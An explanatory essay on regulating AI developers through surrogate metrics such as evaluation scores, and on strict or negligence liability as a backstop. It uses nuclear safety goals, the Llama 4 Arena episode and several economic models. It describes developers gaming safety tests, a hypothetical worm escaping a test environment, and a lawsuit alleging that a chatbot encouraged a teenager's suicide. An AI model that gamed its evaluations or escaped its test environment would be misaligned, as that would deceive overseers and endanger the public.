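# Liability for ultimate harms as a backstop when AI developers are regulated by surrogate metrics

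## What are surrogate metrics, and what is liability for harm?

A surrogate metric is a measurable quantity that a regulator uses in place of the risk it cares about. Regulators of artificial intelligence need surrogate metrics because nobody can observe the chance that a particular AI system will cause a catastrophe, and waiting for one to happen would be too late to prevent it. They instead use something they can check, such as a score on a safety test. Liability for harm is a legal duty to pay for the ultimate harm, meaning the deaths, injuries and losses that regulation exists to prevent, once that harm has happened. A firm can sometimes improve a surrogate metric without reducing the underlying risk, a practice known as gaming. The question is how far liability can make up for that weakness.

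### The nuclear example

Regulators have used surrogate metrics for nuclear power for decades. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required "adequate protection" of the public but didn't define the phrase. Until 1975 nobody had a method for quantifying the safety of the standard American reactor type. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began to work out how safe was safe enough. Hossein Nourbakhsh describes this history in the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025).

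In 1986 the Commission set two health objectives. For an average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1 percent of the cancer risk from all other causes. The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body, converted these objectives to absolute risks in its 2019 guidance for newer reactor designs. They are about 1 in 2 million per plant per year for prompt death and 1 in 500,000 for cancer death.

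No inspector can check a number like that by watching a plant. An analyst has to estimate how often the reactor core might suffer damage, then how much radioactive material would escape, then who would receive what dose, and each estimate brings its own uncertainty. In 1996 the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards called it impractical to rely on the health objectives alone for routine decisions about individual plants. The committee preferred two quantities from earlier in the chain, and the NRC staff attached a guideline figure to each:

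- Core damage frequency is the number of accidents severe enough to damage the core that analysts expect per year of a reactor's operation. The guideline is 1 in 10,000.
- Large early release frequency is the expected yearly number of large escapes of radioactive material that begin before the people nearby can get away. The guideline is 1 in 100,000.

A hundred reactors exactly at the first figure would average one core-damage accident per century. The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018) uses core damage frequency as the surrogate for an individual's risk of dying later from cancer, and large early release frequency as the surrogate for the risk of early death.

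Both figures are guidelines that the staff proposed for judging changes a plant's owner wants to make. If a plant's estimated frequency is above the guideline, the staff expects the owner to propose only changes that lower it or leave it unchanged. The Commission never wrote the figures into its 1986 policy statement. It approved the idea of adding them in 2000, but declined to issue the revised text in 2001.

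It is hard to pick a surrogate that matches its goal. The 1986 statement also suggested that a "large release" should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, and the staff spent several years trying to define a large release. They gave up in 1993, after concluding that any definition would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives. Surrogates also leave out some risks and harms. The Advisory Committee pointed out in 1987 that the available methods of analysis dealt mainly with the design of a plant's systems, so the quality of its day-to-day operation hardly affected the numbers. The numbers don't include contaminated land at all, although the NRC staff observed in 1997 that Chernobyl had shown how large that loss can be. The plant's owner also usually calculates the core damage frequency. An owner could use these weaknesses to improve the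 number without reducing the danger, though they are not evidence that owners cheat.

### The counterparts in AI

The most familiar surrogate metric for AI is the evaluation score. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can write a working computer worm. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) includes evaluations for dangerous capabilities among the precautions that leading AI companies can take. A capability threshold is a level of ability, as measured by such evaluations and set in advance, at which a developer must add safeguards or hold the model back.

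The closest AI equivalent of core damage is an intermediate event such as the theft of model weights. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Like core damage inside an intact containment building, the theft may injure nobody, but it makes a disaster more likely. A regulator could ask a developer to keep the estimated yearly chance of theft below a set limit.

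Surrogate metrics for AI are harder to connect to deaths than those for nuclear reactors. Nuclear engineers can estimate how many people in the surrounding towns would die if a reactor core were damaged, though with wide margins of error. No accepted method exists for calculating an expected number of deaths from an evaluation score or a stolen set of weights. An AI regulator who sets a threshold therefore has to rely on judgement for this step, while a nuclear regulator can use a model, even if its results are open to dispute.

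### What happens when a score becomes a target

Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

Meta's release of its Llama 4 models in the spring of 2025 is an example from AI development. Chatbot Arena was by then a widely followed ranking of AI models. Its visitors submit a request and vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models, and a statistical model turns the votes into ratings. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that a Llama 4 version called Maverick ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Users who tried the public release noticed that it lacked the chatty, emoji-filled style of the version that had won the votes. LMArena, the organisation behind the ranking, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that Meta had entered a model customised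 "to optimize for human preference". The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the ordinary Maverick then ranked 32nd, but cautions that the gaps between models are often marginal. Meta had labelled its entry experimental, so it would be wrong to call this fraud, but the model that earned the high score was not the one released to the public.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a larger audit published the same month, used records of about 2 million Arena votes covering 243 models from 42 providers, from January 2024 to April 2025. It found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before the release of Llama 4, and that the Arena did not require providers to publish the results of variants they dropped. This helps a provider even if all the variants are equally good. Each rating is based on a limited number of votes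 and so is partly luck, which means the highest of 27 ratings will on average be above the rating a single entry would get. To check this on the real Arena, the researchers entered two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

The same team also measured what a developer gains by training on material that resembles the test. They trained three versions of one model, drawing 0, 30 or 70 percent of the training examples from Arena conversations and keeping everything else the same. They then compared each version with a Meta model, Llama 3.1 8B, on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from the Arena. They also tested each version on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

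| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, and the general exam score went slightly down.

The organisers disputed much of this in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They pointed out that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error. They estimated that picking the best of 50 private tests adds only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage fades as new votes arrive. They also objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge, so a gain there proves nothing about the live ranking. Researchers at Cohere led the audit, and they disclose that the company enters its own models in the Arena.

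The objection about margins of error is correct, but the problem remains, because a provider would benefit from the noise by choosing whichever of two equal copies happened to score higher. How much providers gained this way is disputed. The training experiment is stronger evidence, but only if it is read as a result about a fixed test rather than about the Arena.

A developer facing a safety evaluation could use the same tactics, although Singh and colleagues were not studying a regulator and an Arena rating measures what users like, not the risk of catastrophe. The developer could run the test many times and report the best run, train on questions like the ones in the test, or submit a tamer model than the one it sells. A rule can counter any of these tactics once somebody has noticed it. In its reply to the audit, for instance, LMArena announced that if more than ten models had been privately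 tested in parallel, it planned to mark a model's score as provisional until it had received 2,000 fresh votes after release. But the developer knows the model better than the regulator does and can then look for another tactic.

### Tort law from the beginning

Tort law lets someone who has suffered harm sue the person or company responsible for money in a civil court. The victim, called the plaintiff, starts the case. No regulator has to act first, and the harm doesn't have to result from a crime. In the United States, judges have made most tort law case by case, and it differs from state to state, though legislatures can change it.

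Van der Merwe and colleagues illustrate the parts of a liability claim with a hypothetical case. Researchers at an AI company ask a new model to write a sophisticated computer worm to see whether it can. The worm escapes from the test environment and damages millions of machines around the world. If the owner of some of those machines sues, she ordinarily has to show that the company owed her a duty to take reasonable care, that it failed to do so, that this failure caused her loss, and that the loss is of a kind the law compensates. Duty is usually easy to show, because the law imposes it on everyone whose activities foreseeably endanger others. Causation can be much harder. For example, if a thief uses AI to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never find out that an AI system was involved.

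The rule of liability determines what she has to prove about the company's conduct. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008), an economist's summary of the field, distinguishes two basic rules. Under negligence, an injurer pays only if it took less care than the court's standard requires. Under strict liability, an injurer pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. If the worm did $10 million of damage and the company had taken every reasonable precaution, the company would owe nothing under negligence and $10 million under strict liability. Courts usually apply negligence and keep strict liability mainly for unusually dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

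To apply negligence properly, a court must determine how much care the company took and how much it should have taken, whereas to apply strict liability it needs to know only what harm occurred and who caused it. This difference matters when companies can game their evaluations, because a company accused of negligence may offer its scores as evidence of care, and the jury can then be misled by the same scores that misled the regulator.

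Damages are the money a court awards. Compensatory damages equal the victim's loss, and punitive damages are added to punish or deter. Economists see a reason to allow punitive damages because some injurers escape liability. If a company that causes a loss *h* has only a probability *q* of having to pay, its expected payment is *qh*, which is less than the harm. Shavell's correction is to raise the award to *h*/*q*. If only one injurer in four pays for a loss of $10 million, the award should be $40 million, of which $30 million is punitive, so that the expected payment equals the loss.

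### Rules before the harm, payment after it

A safety regulator can act before anybody is hurt. It can demand a test, withhold a licence, or fine a company that skipped a required precaution, even if no accident followed. A court usually awards damages only after an accident. Liability still affects what companies do beforehand, but only through expectation, since a company that expects to pay damages for an accident has a reason to spend money on preventing it.

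Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, named four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm in full, whether it would face a lawsuit at all, and what each system costs to run. For AI, these considerations do not all favour the same system. Knowledge favours liability, since developers understand their systems better than officials do, and a developer facing a damages bill has to use that knowledge without waiting for instructions. The chance that a developer could not pay in full or would not be sued favours regulation. Running costs are less clear. Courts spend money only after harm has occurred, but by estimates that Shavell cites, the liability system consumes a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. A final judgment can also take years.

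Shavell concluded in 1984 that direct regulation suits activities with significant hazards to health or the environment. Van der Merwe and colleagues take a similar view of AI. They would probably choose regulation if they had to pick one, but they see tort law as a useful addition, partly because it can reward safety work beyond what the rules require. Nuclear power already combines the two. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulates operators, and the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 governs their liability and insurance and caps what they owe.

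The proposal for AI is to keep the surrogate metrics and also make developers pay for any ultimate harm. Damages depend on what happened to the victims, so a developer that expects to pay in full cannot reduce its bill just by improving a score. This works only if someone traces the harm to the developer, a court holds the developer liable, and the developer has the money. The last condition is the most doubtful in a catastrophe, because the damages could exceed everything the developer owns. Beyond that point, a larger disaster costs the developer nothing extra.

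## Why would a developer that pays for all harm stop gaming the metric?

A developer that needs permission to release a model will look for the cheapest way to pass the regulator's test. A duty to pay for harm can change which way is cheapest. The invented example below shows the arithmetic.

Suppose a model could cause a disaster costing $10 billion, and its developer has two ways to pass a safety evaluation. Training the model on questions like the ones in the evaluation costs $10 million and leaves the probability of the disaster at 2 percent. Doing real safety work costs $60 million and cuts the probability to 0.5 percent, but the regulator sees a pass in both cases.

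If the developer will never have to pay for the disaster, it saves $50 million by gaming the evaluation. If it is strictly liable, certain to be made to pay, and has enough money to do so, it must add the expected damages to its costs. These are the probability of the disaster multiplied by $10 billion.

| | Training to the test | Real safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of passing | $10m | $60m |
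| Probability of disaster | 2% | 0.5% |
| Expected damages | $200m | $50m |
| Total without liability | $10m | $60m |
| Total with full liability | $210m | $110m |

With liability, the developer saves $100 million by reducing the risk of disaster instead of gaming the metric. Spending more to raise its score leaves its expected damages at $200 million unless the probability of disaster also falls. Because the developer bears the whole loss, its cheapest option is also the cheapest for society.

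Under liability, only the developer has to estimate the 2 percent, because it pays after the harm occurs. A regulator could instead charge each developer in advance for its model's expected harm, which economists call a corrective tax. But the regulator would have to base its estimate on something it can see, presumably the evaluation score. Suppose it takes every pass to mean a 0.5 percent chance of disaster and charges $50 million. The developer that games the evaluation pays $60 million in total and the developer that does the real work pays $110 million, so gaming is again cheaper.

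Shavell (2011), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, makes the same point in general terms. A tax gives the right incentives only if it reflects everything that significantly affects expected harm, which is usually impractical. Liability requires only that injurers pay for the harm that occurs. In his model, the state should use liability fully and add a tax only to make up for the chance that nobody sues.

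### The general rule

The formula behind the example comes from Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*. A party spends an amount *x* on care. The probability of an accident, *p*(*x*), falls as *x* rises, though each further dollar lowers it by less. An accident does harm *h*. The party has a probability *q* of having to pay for it and owns assets worth *y*. It chooses *x* to make this total as small as possible:

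*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

The last term is the smaller of the harm and the party's assets, since nobody can pay more than they have. Victims suffer the whole loss whether or not anyone pays, so the total that matters to society is:

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*

To get a rule for a single precaution, let *c* be its extra cost and Δ*p* the fall in probability that it brings.

- The developer gains by taking the precaution if *c* < *q* × Δ*p* × min(*h*, *y*).
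- Society gains if *c* < Δ*p* × *h*.

In the example, real safety work costs an extra $50 million, because the developer would have to spend $10 million to pass anyway. The work lowers the probability of harm by 1.5 percentage points, and 1.5 percent of the $10 billion harm is $150 million, so it passes both tests. The tests are identical whenever *q* is 1 and the developer's assets are at least as large as the harm.

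In the example, the developer would still do the real work if it expected to pay only $4 billion after a disaster, since 1.5 percent of $4 billion is $60 million. It would go back to gaming the metric if the expected payment fell below about $3.3 billion.

But that slack exists only because the developer has just two options. A real developer can spend a little more or a little less on safety, and in Shavell's model it keeps spending until the last dollar reduces its expected payment by one dollar. If it expects to pay only 40 percent of any harm, it stops when another dollar would still prevent $2.50 of harm. So any shortfall in *q* or assets somewhat reduces the care it takes.

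For a catastrophe, both could fall far short. The rule also depends on strict liability. Under current US law, according to Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, a developer that had done all the standard evaluations would probably owe nothing if someone later bypassed the model's safeguards and misused it.

### Passing the test is still worth something

A developer facing full liability can still gain from gaming the metric, because a pass brings permission to deploy. The developer will pay for that permission if it has to.

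Suppose that real safety work costs $200 million instead of $60 million. Adding $50 million in expected damages brings the developer's total to $250 million. Gaming the evaluation still comes to $210 million, so the developer games it even though it knows it will pay for all the harm.

But in this case the real work isn't worth doing, because it costs $190 million more than gaming and prevents only $150 million of expected harm. The developer switches to gaming when real work costs more than $160 million, which is also the point where its extra cost over gaming exceeds the expected harm it prevents. So a regulator who catches a developer gaming under full liability can't conclude from that alone that the developer neglected a worthwhile precaution.

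This conclusion depends on damages covering the whole loss. Suppose the disaster would cost $15 billion but a court would award only $10 billion. The $200 million of work would be worth doing, because it would prevent $225 million of expected harm at an extra cost of $190 million. The developer still wouldn't do it, because it would save only $150 million in expected damages.

When real work is too expensive, the test wastes money. Without it, the developer would do nothing and expect to pay $200 million in damages. The test leads the developer to spend another $10 million on gaming, without making anyone safer.

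A developer may also game the evaluation as well as doing the real work. Tests are noisy and measure danger only roughly, so a model that is safer after $60 million of work could still narrowly fail. The developer would then spend another $10 million on training to the test. Its total cost would be $120 million, well below the $210 million for gaming alone. Full liability gives the developer a reason to make the model safer but not to stop gaming the test, so the scores would still be unreliable for other purposes, such as comparing developers.

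The developer also chooses whether to release the model. Suppose the release would bring in $80 million before any spending on the test or on damages. Under the metric alone, the developer games the evaluation and keeps $70 million, while the public bears $200 million of expected harm. Under full liability, even the cheapest way to release the model costs $110 million, so the developer doesn't release it.

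Economists distinguish between how carefully a party does an activity and how much of it the party does. Shavell shows that strict liability gives the right incentive for both, because each extra unit of activity adds to the damages the party can expect to pay. A safety test, by contrast, affects the decision to release only through the cost of passing, which is $10 million for a developer willing to game the evaluation.

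Holding the model back is right only if the $80 million is the model's entire value. If users would gain another $100 million that the developer cannot charge for, the release is worth $180 million against a cost of $110 million. Full liability would then block a release that would leave society better off.

### Why keep the test as well?

In the original example, a developer under full liability would do the $60 million of safety work even without a test, because its total cost would be $110 million, compared with $200 million if it did nothing. The test adds nothing here, so using both makes sense only if liability falls short in some way.

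Shavell's 1983 model is the standard attempt to make that case. It includes three of the four considerations Shavell named for choosing between liability and regulation, leaving out administrative costs.

Each party in the model knows how much harm it could do. The regulator knows only how harm is distributed across all the parties, so it has to set one standard of care for everyone, and the best one suits the average party. Less dangerous parties then spend too much on care, and more dangerous ones spend too little. Liability avoids this problem because more dangerous parties expect to pay more in damages and so take more care. But parties take too little care if they might escape a lawsuit or run out of money.

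When a standard is combined with liability, the standard works as a floor, and liability leads the more dangerous parties to spend more than the floor requires. The regulator can therefore set the floor lower than it would without liability. This spares the safer parties some unnecessary expense and does little damage to safety, because the dangerous parties would spend more anyway.

Shavell illustrates this with parties that could cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, with every amount equally likely. If the regulator acts alone, its best standard requires each party to spend $86.12 on care. He then varies the parties' assets and their chance of being sued.

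| Assets | Chance of being sued | Better of the two used alone | Best standard when combined | Parties that the standard affects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 | Those that could do less than about $13,000 of harm |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 | Those that could do less than about $31,000 of harm |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 | All |

If parties have assets of $60,000 and an even chance of being sued, liability would not lead any of them to spend as much as $86.12. The threat of damages then has no effect on anyone's care, and regulation alone would work as well. If every party were instead certain to be sued and able to pay in full, the best standard would be zero.

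Shavell also compares the model with the choices societies have made. In his example, someone cuts down a tree in his backyard and hits a neighbour's garage. Society leaves such accidents mainly to liability, because the owner knows more about the tree than any official could, the neighbour knows whom to sue, and the owner can probably pay. It regulates activities such as nuclear power heavily, because the losses could exceed what the responsible firm owns, or because victims may struggle to trace an illness to its source. Like the tree's owner, a frontier AI developer knows more about its own activity than officials do, but the harm it could do is more like a nuclear operator's. This is a reason to expect that AI would need both liability and regulation.

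The argument doesn't account for gaming, though. The regulator in Shavell's model doesn't know how dangerous each party is, but it can see how much care each party takes, so a party required to spend $70 on care can't pass by spending less.

### When the developer is wrong about the risk

Liability influences a developer's decision through the harm the developer expects to cause. Suppose the developer in the $10 billion example thinks the probability of disaster is a fifth of its true value in both cases, so 0.4 percent after gaming and 0.1 percent after real work. It then expects a total cost of $50 million from gaming and $70 million from real work, so it games the evaluation. After a disaster it would owe the full $10 billion, but that would be too late to change its decision. Managers can easily make this mistake if they rely on the score that their engineers have trained the model to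 achieve.

Shavell extends his model to cover errors of this kind. Only the party knows one part of the possible harm, and only the regulator knows another. In his numerical example, the part known only to the regulator is equally likely to be $0, $10,000 or $20,000. The parties know these odds and act on the average, $10,000. Each party has assets of $80,000 and a 90 percent chance of being sued.

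If the true figure is $10,000, the best standard is again $70. If it is $20,000, the parties are underestimating the danger and the best standard rises to $81. If it is $0, they are already taking more than enough care, and the regulator should require nothing.

This gives a reason to keep a test even when developers can pay, but only if the regulator knows something about the risk that the developers don't. A regulator that receives confidential incident reports from every company might have such knowledge. Shavell assumes that the regulator can't simply pass on what it knows, because the information is too complex or technical. If a regulator can publish the information, a developer that expects to pay for harm has a strong reason to read it.

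### Would larger awards make the test redundant?

Schmitz (2000), in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, questions whether the 1983 model makes a good case for using both systems. Parties in that model can escape lawsuits, but the courts never raise their awards to make up for it. Schmitz finds it unsatisfactory to base a theory on courts that keep making the same error. He sets the award at *h*/*q*, which cancels out the chance of escape, and assumes that every party has the same wealth. Under those conditions, adding regulation to liability never helps.

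In Shavell's example, parties have $80,000 in assets and a 90 percent chance of being sued. If courts multiply awards by 1/0.9, every party that could do up to $72,000 of harm has expected damages equal to that harm, so it takes the right amount of care. Parties that could do more than $72,000 of harm take too little care, because their assets can't cover the full award.

Adding a low safety standard to liability affects only the least dangerous parties, which were already taking the right amount of care, so it makes them overspend. To change the behaviour of the most dangerous parties, the regulator would have to demand more care than liability leads anyone to take. That standard would determine how much care every party takes, and the threat of damages would make no difference. Schmitz finds that regulation alone is best if the parties are poor enough, and that liability alone is best otherwise.

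The result changes when some parties are rich and others are poor. Suppose that regulation would be best for the poor parties and liability for the rich ones. If enough parties are poor, using both is better than using either alone. The standard controls the poor parties, and the prospect of paying damages makes many of the rich ones do more than the standard requires. The best standard is again lower than it would be under regulation alone.

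Schmitz's argument fits AI quite well, since developers range from start-ups to some of the richest companies in the world. He adds that if the regulator could set a different standard for each level of wealth, the case for combining standards with liability would disappear again. Poor parties would face only the standard, and rich parties would face only liability. He notes that people might object to this as unequal treatment under the law.

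Like Shavell, Schmitz assumes that the regulator can verify how much care a party takes. This assumption is reasonable for a fence around a machine, but poor for safety work on an AI model if the developer can produce the same score without doing the work.

### Care that the regulator cannot see

Other economists have dropped that assumption, and their models are closer to the problem of gaming. *Risk-Sharing in the Design of Environmental Policy* (Segerson, 1986), a study of accidental pollution, divides a firm's precautions into those a regulator can observe at reasonable cost and those it can't. An inspector can easily check the design of a hazardous waste landfill, for example, but not the care workers take in handling the waste every day. An AI evaluation score is like the landfill's design, and the safety work behind the score is like the daily handling.

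Segerson found that an efficient policy always includes some liability if the hidden precautions affect the risk. She shows that a regulator cannot efficiently replace liability by demanding more of the precautions it can see.

If the regulator in the AI example makes its evaluation harder, and the cost of gaming it doubles to $20 million, the developer still games it because real work costs at least $60 million. The probability of disaster stays at 2 percent. A harder test would lead the developer to do real work only if it made gaming cost more than real work. A regulator that knew how to design such a test wouldn't need liability to deal with gaming, but it would have to keep redesigning the test as developers found cheaper ways to pass.

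Segerson also found that liability alone is never better than liability combined with regulation of the visible precautions. The two are equally good when the polluter is risk-neutral, meaning it treats a 2 percent chance of losing $10 billion the same as a certain bill for $200 million. Her model leaves out bankruptcy and the difficulty of proving who caused the harm, so this equality is another version of the finding that perfect liability makes the test redundant.

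The $10 billion example also assumes a risk-neutral developer. A developer that would pay much more than $200 million to eliminate that 2 percent chance is risk-averse. For risk-averse polluters, Segerson prefers regulation combined with partial liability, because full liability makes them bear too much risk. They should still bear part of any loss, or they would have no reason to take precautions that no one else can see.

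*The joint use of regulation and strict liability with multidimensional care* (Bhole and Wagner, 2008) comes closest to the situation of an AI developer. In its model, a regulator can observe only some of the kinds of care a firm can take, and a firm that does harm may or may not have to pay damages. Bhole and Wagner found that using regulation and strict liability together can work better than using either alone, even when every firm could pay in full. This matters because much of the earlier work justified joint use by pointing to firms that could not pay.

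Bhole and Wagner also allow for larger awards of the kind Schmitz used. They find that joint use is still beneficial, and that larger awards strengthen the case for it, provided that society is worse off when a firm expects to pay more in liability costs. That condition fails if damages only move money from the firm to its victims, since the victims gain what the firm loses. It could easily hold in practice, because lawsuits are expensive and larger awards give both sides more to fight over. A plausible reason larger awards strengthen the case is that a rule about visible precautions doesn't depend on anyone winning a lawsuit, so the courts have less to achieve through inflated awards.

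Schmitz and these models therefore disagree mostly because they make different assumptions about what a regulator can see. If a regulator could see all of a developer's safety work, Schmitz's argument would be strong, at least for developers of similar wealth. But gaming is a problem because the regulator can't see all of that work, so Segerson's model and Bhole and Wagner's model are the better guide for AI. Both support keeping a test for what a regulator can check and relying on damages for the rest.

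None of these economists had AI in mind, and their models treat the injurer as a single firm. AI products often come from a chain of companies, where one trains a model and others build services on it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models such a chain, with a model provider that bargains with the firms it supplies. In this model, safety costs resemble liability after the harm, and regulations resemble safety rules set beforehand. The paper also discusses an earlier model in which weak safety regulation backfires, but this effect does not appear once competition and bargaining among the firms are included. Whether a weak test is worse than no test may therefore depend on how the companies in the chain deal with one another.

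## Must liability be strict, and would courts make the developer pay?

In the $10 billion example, the developer does real safety work because it is strictly liable and certain to pay. Neither condition clearly holds for an AI developer in the United States today. According to *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to these companies. A court therefore has to judge how careful the developer was.

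### A test score as evidence of care

According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts often treat the breach of a safety statute as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence, and generally treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence. But unless a legislature has said otherwise, they typically regard compliance with regulations as necessary but not sufficient for escaping liability.

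Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, expects much the same for AI. Meeting a government safety standard could be persuasive evidence of reasonable care, so a good score can mislead a jury. But compliance wouldn't be automatic proof, and a company could still lose if its whole industry took too few precautions.

OpenAI has already cited a safety scorecard in its defence in court. In August 2025 the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who had killed himself, sued the company, alleging that its chatbot had encouraged him. In a reply quoted by Ramakrishnan, OpenAI argued that it had tested the model thoroughly, including for effects on users' mental health, and that the model "passed that testing, as shown by the safety scorecard OpenAI publicly releases". The family alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. Nobody has shown that OpenAI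 gamed these tests, but a company that had gamed its tests could offer the same defence. Under strict liability, the scorecard would not affect whether the company had to pay.

The problem would be worse under customary care, the standard courts apply to doctors, which Choi thinks may suit AI better than reasonableness. Under this standard, a doctor is liable only for departing from an established practice of the profession. Choi likes the room this leaves for different methods while the field is unsettled, and notes that obviously unacceptable practices would still lead to liability. But if AI developers customarily run certain evaluations and publish the scores, a developer that trains its model on questions similar to those in the evaluations could claim to have followed the custom.

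In the running example, the developer's choice depends on how reliably the court detects gaming. Suppose that after a disaster the court always clears a developer that did the real safety work, and detects a gamed score with probability *s*. Real work then costs $60 million, with no damages. Gaming costs $10 million plus *s* × $200 million in expected damages, so the developer games the evaluation if *s* is below one quarter.

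One quarter is a fairly low threshold. Under negligence, a developer that does the real work avoids the whole $200 million of expected damages, whereas under strict liability it still expects to pay $50 million. Negligence therefore gives the developer a stronger reason to do the real work if the court can tell real work from gaming, but no reason if the court simply trusts the score.

### Weil's case for strict liability

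Gabriel Weil, a law professor, is the most prominent advocate of strict liability for advanced AI. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he argues that strict liability is especially useful in such a technical field because courts don't have to judge whether the developer took enough care.

His other main argument is that strict liability gives developers a reason to find precautions that nobody requires yet. Researchers don't know how to make very capable AI systems reliably safe, so society needs developers to find new methods as well as use established ones. A developer gains little from looking for new methods if it expects a court to consider only whether it used the established ones. Suppose it could spend $5 million on an unfamiliar safeguard that would cut the probability of the $10 billion disaster from 0.5 to 0.4 percent. Under strict liability, the safeguard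 would save the developer $10 million in expected damages, so it would pay for it. Under negligence, the safeguard would save nothing for a developer that already met the usual standard.

In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) expects courts to ask whether an AI company used well-established safety practices, but not whether it should have built the system at all. He compares this with how courts treat driving. If someone in an SUV runs over a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding. It doesn't ask whether the trip was worth the risk to other people, or whether a lighter car would have been enough.

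Ramakrishnan disagrees about what courts can do. He points out that a court can find it negligent to carry on an activity that nobody can make acceptably safe. In 2014, for example, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He accepts that few judges would let a jury punish a driver for taking the scenic route, but says that social norms permit ordinary driving and don't permit a company to release a dangerous AI system on the grounds that nobody could have predicted its behaviour. He found no AI developer that had tried this defence in court. Those he found had argued that they took reasonable precautions.

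The drug case is a good answer to the claim that negligence law can never cover the decision to release a model, because a jury can hold a developer liable for a plainly reckless release. It does less to answer the point about the $5 million safeguard, because it's hard to see how a jury could fault a developer for leaving out a precaution that no expert witness has heard of.

### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence

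The strongest argument against strict liability concerns benefits that a developer cannot charge for. In the earlier example, strict liability blocked a release that would cost $110 million in safety work and expected harm, but would bring the developer $80 million and users another $100 million. Under negligence, the developer spends $60 million on real safety work, expects to owe nothing, and releases the model. Without the users' $100 million, strict liability is the better rule, because under negligence the careful developer still releases the model and makes $20 million while society loses $30 million.

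Weil would reward AI's benefits to others with subsidies, such as grants, tax credits and prizes for the most useful kinds of AI. He sees no reason to let developers impose risks on strangers as an indirect reward for doing good elsewhere. He argues that liability will mostly lead developers to make their systems much safer if they can do so without making them much less useful.

According to Ramakrishnan, a general subsidy wouldn't fix the problem, because liability also affects how a model answers individual requests. A developer must decide, for instance, how freely its model should discuss safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If it must pay whenever someone uses the answer for self-harm, it will train the model to refuse too often, however large its subsidy. Only a subsidy tied to that kind of answer would change the decision, and he doubts any legislature could design one for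 each of the many things a general-purpose model does.

This seems right for everyday questions, where users get most of the benefit and each answer carries a small risk. It matters less for a disaster costing billions, where the harm avoided by withholding answers is more likely to exceed their value.

Misuse by other people raises a similar problem. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches coding so well that a novice learns enough to steal from a cryptocurrency wallet. Under a fully general rule of strict liability, the developer would have to pay for the theft. He thinks virtually every court would reject that result. He says the same of a case in which a university carelessly retrains a sound model to diagnose rare diseases and harms a patient. The university may well be liable, but making the original developer pay too would discourage the developer from sharing the model with anyone.

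A narrower rule would apply strict liability only to some AI models, treating them like the abnormally dangerous activities that already carry it, such as using explosives or, in an example from Weil's Noema essay, keeping a pet tiger. The rule might cover a model that can design a new pathogen but not one that sends e-mails.

It is doubtful that courts would extend the category to AI. Ramakrishnan notes that they have generally refused to apply it to companies that sell dangerous things, as opposed to the people who use them. The Third Restatement, an influential summary of American tort law, also excludes activities in common usage, and he expects dangerous capabilities to spread to many developers. Weil replies that training and deploying frontier models are clearly not in common usage at present, because they take enormous computing resources. That answers the common-usage objection for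 as long as frontier models stay expensive.

Ramakrishnan has another objection, which a legislature couldn't avoid by changing the law. If strict liability covers a model that can attack a power grid by itself, it is unclear whether it should also cover a model that finds flaws in sophisticated code, or one that finds flaws in simple code. He thinks the only sensible way to draw the line is to ask how much risk each model poses and what justifies releasing it, which courts already ask under negligence.

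### The malfunction doctrine

Ramakrishnan would change negligence law by having courts adopt what he calls a behavioural malfunction doctrine. A plaintiff who showed that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way could go to the jury without any other evidence that the developer was careless. He thinks that if a chatbot urges a teenager to kill himself, the family shouldn't have to reconstruct the company's safety procedures before a jury can find for them.

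Courts could define a malfunction as behaviour that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it, that violates clear expectations of safety, or that is contrary to the developer's own intentions. In a stronger version of the proposal, the developer would lose unless it proved it had taken reasonable care. The doctrine would also help plaintiffs who can't find an expert witness. Many of the people qualified to testify about frontier models used to work for the companies that build them, or need those companies' permission to study their systems.

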